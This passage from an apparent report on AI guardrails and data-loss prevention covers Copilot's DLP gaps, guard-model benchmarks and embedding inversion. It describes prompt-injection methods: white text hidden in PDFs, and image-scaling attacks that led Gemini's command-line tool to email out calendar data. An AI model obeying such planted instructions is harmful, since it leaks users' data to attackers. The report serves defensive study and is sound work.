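
The article concludes that PIGuard performed admirably, as the only detector with good scores on both kinds of content. But it flagged 26% of harmless material, which would make it very hard to use on every tool response. If an agent receives 20 harmless responses and each has an independent 26% chance of setting off an alarm, only about one job in 400 finishes without an alarm. At Sentinel's rate of 6%, about 29% of jobs would. For 95% of jobs to finish without an alarm, the detector could flag no more than about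 one harmless response in 400. In Foundry, if alarms are set to block at tool calls, each false alarm there stops the agent until the user sends another message.

The real rate could be quite different, because the harmless examples were prompts, not emails or tables. The test doesn't show how often these detectors would flag a normal customer email.

Mozilla.ai also tested two general-purpose judge models, GLIDER and FlowJudge, on tool calls. The dataset, HammerBench, had 13,054 examples of requests and the calls an agent made in response. The judges had to decide whether each call used an existing tool, suited the request and included the necessary details. GLIDER's F1 score was 0.38 out of 1. FlowJudge's was 0.09, but rose to 0.50 after the team added three examples to its instructions.

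FlowJudge was also inconsistent. Three runs on the same calls agreed only modestly, with agreement scores of 0.26 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For one correct call, it gave full marks in one run and partial marks in the other two. In one of its explanations, it found that the call met all three criteria but still marked it down for a missing detail.

Neither judge was built for this task, and newer models may well do better. The test also measured whether calls were correct, not whether they were safe. A call that sends a customer's records to the wrong person can be well formed, so a high score on HammerBench would not show that a judge could prevent leaks.

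### A proposed standard for control points

A developer who moves an agent from one vendor's toolkit to another may currently have to rebuild the agent's checks. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* proposed a common format, the Agent Control Specification. It defines five checkpoints: input, the model, state, tool execution and output. Developers write their rules in a policy file that stays with the agent, and any toolkit that adopts the specification can enforce them.

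Microsoft compares this with the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. IBM and the agent software company CrewAI were among the partners that endorsed the specification at launch, but they were still building the software to connect their products to it. The launch therefore shows interest in a standard, but not how many agents will use one.

Microsoft's five checkpoints cover more than the two that AWS checks in a Converse call, and the state checkpoint could cover an agent's stored information, which most of the vendors' lists leave out. But Microsoft's announcement doesn't list a separate checkpoint for tool descriptions, handoffs or reasoning. It also describes the controls as deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result, yet it allows language models to act as judges. FlowJudge's three runs suggest that those judges may not be deterministic.

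Microsoft released a companion tool, ASSERT, that turns a company's written policies into test cases. A developer runs the tests, adds controls where the agent fails, and runs the tests again. The tests could reveal an empty control point, but only if they send something through it.

Microsoft has also extended the rules of its DLP product, Purview, to agents built in Foundry, through a feature in public preview since June 2026. The feature can detect and block sensitive data in prompts and other traffic. A company that has defined its confidential data for email could use the same definitions for its agents, but they would apply only at the steps the feature inspects.

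## Are files and emails checked like typed text?

Microsoft 365 Copilot often does not check files and emails the way it checks typed text. Customers can apply Purview's DLP rules to Copilot, but in April 2026 Microsoft stated in its documentation that DLP checked the text a user typed into a prompt and could not scan a file uploaded with it. Copilot could therefore accept a spreadsheet containing ten thousand card numbers even if it would refuse a prompt with a single card number typed into it.

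### What the Copilot rules read

One kind of rule looks for sensitive information in typed text. According to Microsoft, Copilot scans the prompt when the user submits it. If the prompt contains something on the customer's list, such as a Social Security number or the code name of a planned merger, Copilot doesn't answer, and it doesn't search the company's data or the web. A milder version of the rule blocks only the web search, so the sensitive information doesn't go to an outside search provider.

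Another kind of rule covers the files and emails that Copilot retrieves to answer a question, which Microsoft calls grounding data. It checks each item's sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", but not its contents, and keeps the contents of labelled items out of the answer. In April 2026, an unlabelled file full of card numbers therefore got past both kinds of rule, because the other kind checked only what the user typed.

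Even with a labelled file, the check could depend on where the user made the request. In March 2025, when the feature was in preview, Microsoft warned that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat window but would summarise it if the user asked from inside the document. By April 2026 the rule also worked inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but only for files stored in Microsoft's cloud services, SharePoint and OneDrive.

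A Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains why it mattered where a file was stored. Copilot's software looked up each label using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address. A document on a laptop has no such address, so the lookup failed even though Word could read the label in the open document. Microsoft changed the Office programs so that they send Copilot the label. It began releasing the change in mid-April and expected to finish by the end of June.

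The table shows how coverage changed for a customer that has switched on the relevant rules.

| What Copilot receives | April 2026 | Latest status, June to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Checked | Checked |
| File uploaded with a prompt | Not scanned | Not scanned; preview due in January 2027 |
| Labelled Office file in SharePoint or OneDrive | Blocked | Blocked |
| Labelled Office file stored elsewhere | Not covered | Covered in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, if the release finished on schedule |
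| Unlabelled file that Copilot retrieves | Not checked | Not checked; preview due in January 2027 |
| Labelled email sent before 2025 | Not covered | Still a listed gap in June |
| Calendar invitation | Not covered | Still a listed gap in June |
| Email from outside the company | No specific rule | Optional rule in preview |

The fourth row is uncertain because Wombatech's *Learn about using Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention to protect interactions*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation from June 2026, still lists only SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft may not have updated the page. A customer can test this by labelling a harmless document, saving it on a laptop and asking Copilot to summarise it.

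Rules can also take effect late. A new or edited rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. If someone labels a document while it is open in Word, the rule doesn't apply until the file is reopened.

### What Microsoft has announced since

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft named three ways sensitive data can reach Copilot: typed text, files attached or linked in a prompt, and grounding data. Microsoft's *information protection and governance* page announces checks on the contents of attached and linked files, and of unlabeled retrieved files. Both are due in public preview in January 2027. Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026) warned customers on December 1 that uploaded and linked files would remain unscanned until then.

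Microsoft can evidently inspect uploaded files. In a notice updated in December 2025, it described an Edge browser feature that checks files being uploaded to other companies' AI apps, with rules based on size, type and sensitive contents. The gap in Copilot therefore probably arose because Microsoft had not connected an existing inspection engine to the upload button. Similarly, AWS's guardrails could process tool text but skipped it in Converse calls.

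Checking retrieved files for sensitive contents would reduce the system's dependence on labels, which are hard to keep complete. Microsoft's automatic labelling can now handle 500,000 files per customer per day, up from 100,000, so labelling 20 million files would take 40 days instead of 200. But Purview classifies files as people create, open or share them, so it may never have classified a contract that nobody has opened for years, and Copilot can still retrieve that contract. Microsoft plans to rescan old files automatically when it improves its detection rules.

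The rule for outside email is meant instead to keep planted instructions, like those in the EchoLeak attack, away from Copilot. It compares the sender's domain with a list of the company's own domains and doesn't check the message's text, so innocent-looking wording can't get an email past it. However, if a colleague forwards an outside email, the sender's domain is presumably the company's own.

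The rule also excludes a lot of useful material, so a support team that mostly answers customers' emails could hardly use it. It applies to old messages as well as new ones, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question (Office 365 for IT Pros, *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, 2026). The rule is off by default, and in November Microsoft (2026) postponed its general release from early 2027 to June 2027.

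### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a DLP rule that excluded them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes Microsoft's response, based on the company's service notice, CW1226324. On February 3, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. On February 10, Microsoft said it was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by February 24.

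At least 20 days passed between the first report and the rollout, and the fault could have begun long before that report. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's notices don't show when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

The Sent Items gap is surprising because confidential emails that employees write normally end up in that folder. Office 365 for IT Pros argued that it should have been easy to test. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The rule protected the contents, but the reply still confirmed that somebody had written about Project Bunny.

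Microsoft replied that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. In a fuller statement, published in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, it said the user had written the emails. It added that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience".

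Copilot works with the permissions of the person who asks, so a summary should not have shown one employee another's confidential mail unless they could already open it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that sent messages often include the thread they reply to, so a summary may contain text written by other people. The user would normally have received those messages too.

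The reply doesn't address the purpose of the rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, distinguishes a person's permission to read a file from the model's permission to process it. A DLP rule for Copilot deals only with the second. If a law firm had promised a client that no AI system would process the client's documents, a Copilot summary of a lawyer's draft would have broken that promise, even if only the lawyer saw it. The lawyer might also have pasted the summary into a new, unlabelled document.

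It's also hard to accept that the data protection policies remained intact. Customers' settings had not changed, but for two folders the rule was switched on and did nothing, like Equifax's inspection device. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes Harry Mylonas, a governance architect at AWS, who argued that customers' security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push". AWS competes with Microsoft, but the point is fair, and it applies to AWS's customers too. Customers can't inspect the provider's code, but they can put a harmless labelled message in every mail folder and regularly ask Copilot about each one.

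Bertram describes a stronger control for a small number of files. A label can encrypt a file and withhold the right to extract its text, which stops Copilot from summarising it even where a DLP rule has no effect. But people then can't copy text from the file, wherever it goes. Another label setting turns Copilot off in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but Copilot can still use the file in Teams and Copilot Chat.

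### Why files are harder to check

Each file format needs its own software to read it or attach a label to it, so vendors tend to add formats one at a time. According to Microsoft, people could label sections of OneNote notebooks from March 2026, and labeling for MP4 videos entered preview in May. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reports in its November summary that DLP was being extended to older Office formats. Until a format is supported, a company's rules may not apply to those files, even if the rules themselves are complete.

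Long documents take more time and memory to inspect, so a vendor may limit the file size or the amount of text a guardrail checks. Suppose a guardrail checks only the first 10,000 words of a 60,000-word contract. If an account number is equally likely to be anywhere in the contract, even a perfect detector has a one in six chance of finding it.

The guardrail could instead split the contract into six pieces and check each one, at about six times the cost. But splitting can cause new mistakes. DLP rules often require a minimum number of matches so that a single harmless match doesn't trigger an alarm. If a rule requires ten account numbers and each piece has two, no piece triggers the rule, even though the contract has twelve. The software has to add up the matches across all the pieces, and the pieces should overlap so that every number appears whole in at least one of them.

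As with encoded text, an operator must either block or allow a file that the guardrail can't fully read. Blocking all such files may stop employees from using the assistant on the long reports it is most useful for. A sensible compromise might be to block them only when they come from outside the company or from a folder that holds sensitive data.

Files also carry metadata, such as a title, author and label, which can be sensitive even when the contents are protected. Copilot's label rule keeps a blocked document's contents out of an answer, but the document can still appear in the answer's citations. If its title is "Plan to close the Leeds office", the citation reveals the planned closure. Comments, tracked changes, speaker notes and hidden spreadsheet columns can also expose sensitive information, because a person can easily overlook them and a program may read all of them.

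### Text that only the software reads

A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters on a page, including their colour and size. Software that extracts the text for an AI model often keeps only the characters. The model then receives white text on a white background like any other text, while a person sees a blank space. The hidden text uses ordinary letters, unlike the invisible Unicode characters described earlier, so a filter that deletes unusual characters doesn't remove it.

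In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 research papers posted online before peer review. The authors had used white text or extremely small type to tell AI models to review the papers favourably. The unchecked channel was the paper itself, which a reviewer might upload to a chatbot without noticing the instructions. One author defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who relied on AI. That defence is weak, because an instruction to give praise would have helped the author whether or not it exposed anybody.

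The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, declared that hiding a prompt in a submitted paper to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct. It had already forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models, but it compared hiding such a prompt to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. It allowed hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who broke the ban.

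Rules of this kind can deter authors who have a reputation to lose, but they would do little against an anonymous sender of an invoice with hidden instructions, so a company also needs a technical check. One option is to compare the text extracted from a file with the text visible on the displayed page, and to flag anything that appears only in the extracted text. This takes more processing, and some hidden text is legitimate. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and many files include descriptions of pictures for blind readers. A guardrail that deleted all hidden text would make the assistant worse at reading those files, so it may be better to keep the text, check it for instructions and tell the user it is there.

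## Do checks on text carry over to images and audio?

A DLP rule that searches text finds nothing in a screenshot of a customer list, a scanned contract or a recorded phone call, because none of these files stores its words as text. To check them, a company has to convert them into text or use a classifier trained on images or audio. Recent tests suggest that guardrails built for several media catch harmful images and speech about as often as harmful text. They do much worse on video and on requests whose meaning depends on a picture and its caption together, and some major products don't check audio.

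### How DLP products read images

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the letters in a picture into text, and a DLP product can then apply its existing rules to that text. In May 2026, Microsoft offered OCR in more than 150 languages for email, Teams messages, stored files and employees' computers. It was off by default, and customers had to set up separate billing. As of August 2026, Netskope's *OCR* lists the feature as part of the company's advanced DLP product, and OPSWAT's *Optical Character Recognition (OCR)* lists seven supported languages, which do not include Spanish or Chinese.

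Technical limits are probably a bigger obstacle than price. Microsoft charged $1 for every 1,000 images and counted each page of a scanned PDF as one image, so checking a ten-page contract cost one cent. But it scanned only images that people uploaded after the customer turned OCR on, so older scans went unread. Employees' computers sent images to Microsoft's cloud, by default up to 1,024 megabytes per device per day, and scanning stopped when a device reached that limit. About 20 images of the largest permitted size would use it up, although an administrator could raise it. Endpoint Protector's *Limitations of Server-Based OCR for DLP* adds that cloud-based OCR causes delays and can't protect an offline computer. Endpoint Protector promotes a competing design, but the second point is clearly right, because an offline computer can't send images to the cloud.

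Coverage also depended on where the image was. Until mid-2026, Microsoft's DLP on Windows computers could read a screenshot saved as a picture but skipped one pasted into a Word document or a PDF. Microsoft (2026) called this a "detection blind spot" and expected to finish fixing it by the end of June. In email, OCR read at most 20 embedded images per file, so it would miss ten screenshots in a presentation with 30.

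OCR also makes mistakes, and a single misread digit can make a rule for exact numbers fail. If the software reads 99% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it reads all sixteen digits of a card number correctly about 85% of the time. The arithmetic check on card numbers rejects any number with one wrong digit, so the rule would miss most misread numbers. OCR can also lose a page's layout. If it reads a table column by column, a card number may end up far from its expiry date, and a rule that looks for the two close together finds no match.

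### Converting speech to text or classifying the sound

Designers of AI guardrails can likewise either transcribe speech and pass the transcript to a text guardrail or train a classifier on the audio itself.

Transcription lets a company reuse its text rules on audio, but it adds delay and errors. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026), which presents a competing design, puts the delay for transcription and a text check at about a quarter to a third of a second, which a caller might notice. It also cites word error rates of 8 to 12% in noisy recordings. Because of such an error, a guardrail for a payment assistant might approve a transfer of 100 when the customer said 1,000.

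Some topics are harder to transcribe than others. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made noticeably more errors on artificial dialogues about self-harm than on other topics. The smaller version sometimes made nearly three times as many errors as the larger one, so a company that chooses it to save time could lose accuracy where a miss is most serious. Training a guardrail on typical transcription errors can help. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) did this by converting some of their training text to speech and back, and their text guardrail's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.8%.

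Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone. If a caller says "I'm fine" while crying, a text guardrail receives only the words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) covers 206 test conditions in which the voice carried a relevant cue. A pipeline of Whisper and a language model responded almost identically to the recording and to a transcript; the difference was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Eleven systems that directly process sound responded more to the recording than this pipeline did.

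It is less clear how much using audio instead of transcripts improves moderation. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) reports a test on video and live-streaming data from more than 100 regions. With transcripts, the moderation system scored 0.447 and 0.559 out of 1 on two sets of policies, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Replacing the transcripts with audio added 0.041 for the set in which tone and background sounds often matter, and 0.003 for the other. Both gains were smaller than the margin of error on the original scores, though adapting the whole model to the task increased the gains.

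A model that receives the sound may also fail to use it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), when the words were enough to answer, pipelines that transcribed the audio first were at least as accurate as every openly available speech model tested. They also did better on emotion and sarcasm, where hearing the voice should have helped.

A classifier trained on sound or pictures also needs labelled examples of everything it should detect, and one trained to recognise violence can't compare a recording with a customer's list of account numbers.

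AudioGuard therefore uses both designs. One part checks the sound for gunfire, screams, a child's voice or the voice of a known public figure, while the other transcribes the speech and classifies the words. Developers can write rules that combine the two, for example to block misinformation only when it is in a public figure's voice.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general-purpose models on speech designed to be risky because of both the voice and the words. Google's Gemini 3 was correct about the words in 93.4% of cases but about the voice in only 35.7%. AudioGuard scored 93.6% on words and 83.2% on voices. The gap on voices is probably larger than most companies would see, because the test required models to name public figures and AudioGuard's sound classifier has labels for more than 6,000 of them. The team also kept only unsafe examples that ordinary transcript checks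 failed to flag. AudioGuard's check on words still had the language gap found in other guardrails, with an F1 score of 0.862 in English and 0.562 in Hindi.

### Which media the vendors check

In June 2026, Microsoft exempted prompts and outputs processed by audio models such as Whisper from Foundry's guardrails. If a developer passes Whisper's transcript to a chat model, that model's guardrail can check it as text. But a transcript that goes straight into a support ticket or an archive doesn't get that check.

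Amazon Bedrock has checked images for longer than it has checked tool traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertised that customers could block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content, which is a maximum, not an average. As of July 2026, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks as the categories covered in four regions. In the other supported regions, the filter is in preview and doesn't cover misconduct or prompt attacks.

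The developer has to switch on image checking, and AWS's sample configuration leaves it off for misconduct and prompt attacks. The filter accepts PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 megabytes. It evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, so it would leave most of a photographed letter unchecked.

In its July 2026 overview, AWS mentions images only for these harm filters, not for the filter that masks personal information. This is a larger gap for a company worried about data loss, because a screenshot of customer records would not normally fall into any of the six harm categories.

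As of August 2026, OpenAI's free moderation service accepts text and images but doesn't classify audio, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. Only six of its 13 categories cover images. For the other seven, which include harassment and hate, the service gives an image sent without text a score of 0. A screenshot of a threatening message, sent alone, would therefore score 0 for harassment, even if the same words would score highly as text.

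Software that reads only the scores could mistake this 0 for a clean result. But the service also reports which types of input each score applies to, so a developer can tell an unchecked image from a harmless one. The version of the service's model that OpenAI listed in May 2026 dates from September 2024.

Openly available guard models cover more media. The comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) includes text-only guards such as Qwen3Guard and several that accept images, such as Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5. *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) each present a guard for text, images, video and audio.

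### How accuracy compares across media

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guardrails, eight of them built or trained for that purpose. The benchmark has more than 183,000 examples from 37 datasets. The table shows the share of harmful requests that selected models caught when each request used a single medium. The last column shows false alarms on harmless images paired with wording typical of attempts to get around safeguards.

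| Model | Text | Audio | Images | Video | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 89% | 96% | 65% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 95% | 31% | 37% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 95% | 93% | 26% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 99% | 97% | 8% | 74% |
| MultiGuard | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| Average of all models tested | 86% | 90% | 89% | 42% | 46% |

Most of the models handled audio and images about as well as text, but not video. MultiGuard's 98% catch rate on video is weak evidence that it was an exception, because it also flagged 55% of blank videos. The average catch rate for video rose from 42% to 76% when text accompanied it, and to 93% with both text and audio. The models may have relied mainly on the words, although the examples also differed between these tests.

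The last column is a hard test because of its suspicious wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, flagged only 2% of ordinary questions about harmless images. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B still flagged 21% of these and 47% of ordinary questions about videos, which would make it impractical for most products.

The models also struggled with images and text that are unsafe only in combination. A photo of a house is harmless, and so is the question "When is nobody here?", but together they could be a request for help with a burglary. OCR wouldn't help, because the photo contains no words. On a dataset of such pairs, the models caught an average of 39%.

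*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, also reports a weakness when images and text are combined. The guard model GuardReasoner-VL had an average F1 score of 0.84 on text requests and 0.86 on images alone, but 0.65 on images with text. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was more consistent, with scores of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.83 in the same order. These averages come from different datasets, so small differences between them may not mean much.

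Ant Group's own benchmark provides better evidence about false alarms. It contains 10,697 harmful images and 29,966 harmless but sensitive ones, which are meant to represent material such as medical or artistic pictures. The false alarm rates below are calculated from these counts and the published precision and recall.

| Guard | Harmful images caught | Harmless but sensitive images flagged |
|---|---|---|
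| LLaVAShield | 99% | 68% |
| SingGuard-8B | 96% | 15% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 72% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53% | 8% |

LLaVAShield had the highest catch rate, but it also flagged two thirds of the harmless images. SingGuard did much better, but Ant Group built both the guard and the benchmark, so the comparison may favour it. Reasoning through the rules first raised SingGuard's image score only from 0.906 to 0.912, while increasing the time per item from 0.43 seconds in its fast mode to 7.28 seconds.

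These tests mostly cover harmful requests, and results may differ for leaks of private data. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), which tests models themselves instead of separate guardrails, reports that the models were not substantially less safe overall with speech than with text. But in its harder privacy tests, even the strongest model leaked far more when the input was audio.

### Images that change when a system resizes them

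An image guardrail can also fail because it checks a different picture from the one the model receives. AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to a model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an image can look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once shrunk. This is another case of parser disagreement, and Lohn's *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) had already described the same weakness in computer vision systems.

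Trail of Bits, a security firm, found the problem in several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and in the AI service Genspark. In a test of Gemini's command-line tool, the hidden instructions made the assistant send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool showed no preview of the shrunken image, and its configuration approved tool calls without asking the user. Google's Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, not the shrunken version the model received.

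Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If a system has to alter an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive. An automated guardrail should check that same version, so developers should place it after the last resizing step.

The guardrail could still fail to recognise the instructions in the final image. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be designing the system so that text inside an image can't trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

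## What do embeddings reveal, and are they checked?

A guardrail can transcribe a recording or read the words in a screenshot, but an embedding is only a list of decimals. Even so, researchers have often recovered short texts word for word from their embeddings. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings are private because they are only numbers, which is wrong at least for short texts. AWS's guardrails don't work on embedding models. This is usually reasonable, but it matters when somebody copies the stored embeddings.

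### How text becomes an embedding

An embedding model returns a list of numbers, called a vector, that has the same length whether the text is a word or a paragraph. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so "my parcel never came" should be closer to "missing delivery" than to "reset my password". Software usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

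To make its files searchable, a company splits them into passages, uses a model to embed each one, and stores the vectors in a vector database such as Pinecone, Weaviate or Chroma. When the office agent searches, the same model has to embed the search phrase, and the software then retrieves the text of the passages whose vectors are closest to the phrase's vector. Some companies keep the text themselves and send only vectors to an outside database service, which identifies the matching entry.

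A DLP rule that looks for sixteen digits can find a card number in a passage but not in the passage's embedding, which is a list of decimals. No single decimal stands for a digit, and every word in the passage can affect the whole list. The rule might also raise false alarms, because a decimal written to sixteen places can look like a card number, and about one random string of digits in ten passes the checksum used for card numbers. Fingerprinting fails too, because an embedding contains no words to compare. A DLP product can't decode an embedding before scanning it, as it can with Base64, because no fixed rule turns an embedding back into text. A company could search outgoing traffic for exact copies of its stored embeddings, but this would miss new ones, such as those made from search phrases.

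An embedding may still contain the information in the original passage. At 32 bits per number, an embedding of 1,536 numbers takes up 49,152 bits, while 70 characters of plain text take up 560. A short text would easily fit, though this doesn't prove that the embedding preserves it.

### How much text researchers have recovered

*Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that in 2020 Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, but not their order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recovered whole texts. It guesses a text, embeds the guess, and uses the difference between that embedding and the original one to improve the guess, for up to 50 rounds. In one example, the original text was about a German painter. The first guess had the wrong birth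 date and birthplace, and the fourth was exact. Matching embeddings indicate that a guess is correct, because two different texts rarely have the same embedding.

This attack requires the vectors and the ability to send text to the model that produced them. Morris and colleagues consider this realistic because so many companies use the same few models, and anyone can pay to use a commercial one. In one comparison, the system recovered 52% of texts exactly when it could embed its guesses with the model, but 4% when it couldn't.

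Recovery also depends on length. The table gives the best results on texts similar to those used in training. The last column is an F1 score for individual tokens.

| Embedding model and text | Average length | Recovered exactly | Token F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92% | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | 32 tokens | 61% | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | 81 tokens | 8% | 84 |

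On unfamiliar news articles of 128 tokens, the F1 score fell to 52. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer, and companies commonly embed longer passages, so these results don't show that somebody could reconstruct a whole contract from its vectors. But search phrases are short, so the office agent's searches could be more exposed than the files it searches.

A partly recovered text can still do harm. The team tested its system on 32-token excerpts from hospital notes, chosen so that each contained an invented patient name. The system recovered only 26% of the excerpts exactly but 89% of the full names.

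The models in those tests are now old. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published results for the same method on two newer commercial models, with GTR-base for comparison. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, and counted a text as recovered if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Mistral's mistral-embed |
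|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions and instructions | 15% | 47% | 32% |
| General instructions | 11% | 25% | 19% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8% | 20% | 13% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9% | 14% | 10% |
| Computer code | 6% | 10% | 7% |

These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time. When Morris and colleagues tracked several guesses at once, the share of texts they recovered exactly from GTR-base embeddings rose from 41% to 92%.

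The high figure for health texts may overstate what embeddings reveal. The texts were ordinary prompts containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not patient records, and many may have shared predictable wording. A system that has learned how such prompts usually begin can guess part of the text without the embedding, and the study had no test to separate these guesses from text recovered from the embedding. It also didn't measure how often the system recovered numbers correctly, so the risk to the card number in the earlier example is unknown.

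### Translating vectors from an unknown model

A company might hope to protect its vectors by using a private embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't enough to keep the contents secret. In the paper, the attacker has a large collection of vectors and a different embedding model, and knows that the vectors came from, say, English text. The attacker can't use the private model and has no texts paired with their vectors.

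The method relies on different models arranging meanings in similar patterns. Someone could line up two maps of a city by their street layouts, even if the maps had different scales and orientations. Jha and colleagues trained a translator to line up two sets of vectors in roughly this way. Its output had to resemble real vectors from the second model and preserve the distances between texts, and translating a vector into the second model's space and back had to produce something close to the original.

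The translator was tested on pairs of text embedding models, using batches of 8,192 texts of the kind it had trained on. Depending on the pair, 82% to 100% of translated vectors were closer to the correct text's vector than to any other in the batch. Medical records were much harder, with results from 1% to 100%. The 100% came from two models with the same underlying design, whose vectors were already fairly similar.

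Once the vectors are in a familiar model's format, an attacker can try to recover text from them. The team did this with the method from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025), which doesn't need separate training for each embedding model. With the best pairs of models, it extracted some information from 80% of emails. This is limited evidence, because the sample had only 50 emails, GPT-4o judged whether a reconstruction revealed anything, and the published examples are vague. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a garbled phrase about an "upcoming expense statement". An attacker would learn the topic, and sometimes a name, but not the full message.

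The team also tried to infer patients' conditions by choosing the ten closest matches from 2,673 disease descriptions. For models with different underlying designs, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation.

A private model therefore still seems worth having, because it limits the leak to rough subject matter instead of exact wording. The size of the collection also matters. In one test, a translator trained on 50,000 of the unknown model's vectors found the right match 81% of the time, compared with 1% for one trained on 10,000. A small company's database might be safe from this attack, though Jha and colleagues expect better methods.

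### Why Bedrock's guardrails skip embedding models

As of October 2026, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that embedding models don't support guardrails. Customers can use guardrails with Knowledge Bases, the Bedrock service that retrieves passages from a company's documents.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. An embedding model produces no text for an output filter to check. A harm filter on its input could also make search worse. If the filter blocked a customer's complaint because it contained a threat, the complaint would be missing from the results when the support team needed it. The company can check text for account numbers before embedding it, and a guardrail can check retrieved passages before the agent uses them, although some Bedrock settings leave out retrieved text, as described earlier.

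But a check after retrieval protects only data that leaves through the search. If a thief copies the database, or an employee sends a backup to a contractor, nobody retrieves a passage and the guardrail never runs. Similarly, when the office agent sends an embedded search phrase to an outside database, a guardrail on the agent's final reply doesn't limit what the database's operator can work out from the phrase.

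In these cases, any text check has to come before the embedding. AWS's newer checking service could do this if the developer calls it at that step. Replacing account numbers with a placeholder before embedding would keep them out of the vectors. Employees could no longer use this search to find a passage by its account number, but an ordinary database is better at exact lookups.

### Protecting stored vectors

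Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings the same way as the original text, and Elaasar and Lopes add that a company should keep them no longer than the text. A company that follows this advice can't treat its vector database as anonymised data, and when it deletes a document it has to delete the vectors too.

Some databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave it on the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports an experiment with 5,000 Wikipedia records, in which the deleted vectors took up as much disk space as the live ones. In Weaviate, the stored data grew after the deletion, from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes. The researchers then tried to recover text from deleted vectors. The results scored 0.167 for one database and 0.207 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures shared wording in the same order. The reconstructions had little of the original wording, but a company that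 has promised to erase a customer's data should still find out when its database removes it from the disk.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, presents access rules as the main defence in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. It warns that when several groups share a vector database, one group's search can return another group's material, without anyone having to reconstruct it from embeddings. Desjardins had a similar problem with the copies in its shared folder. OWASP recommends using a database that enforces permissions and separates each group's data, tagging data by sensitivity, and keeping tamper-proof logs of retrievals.

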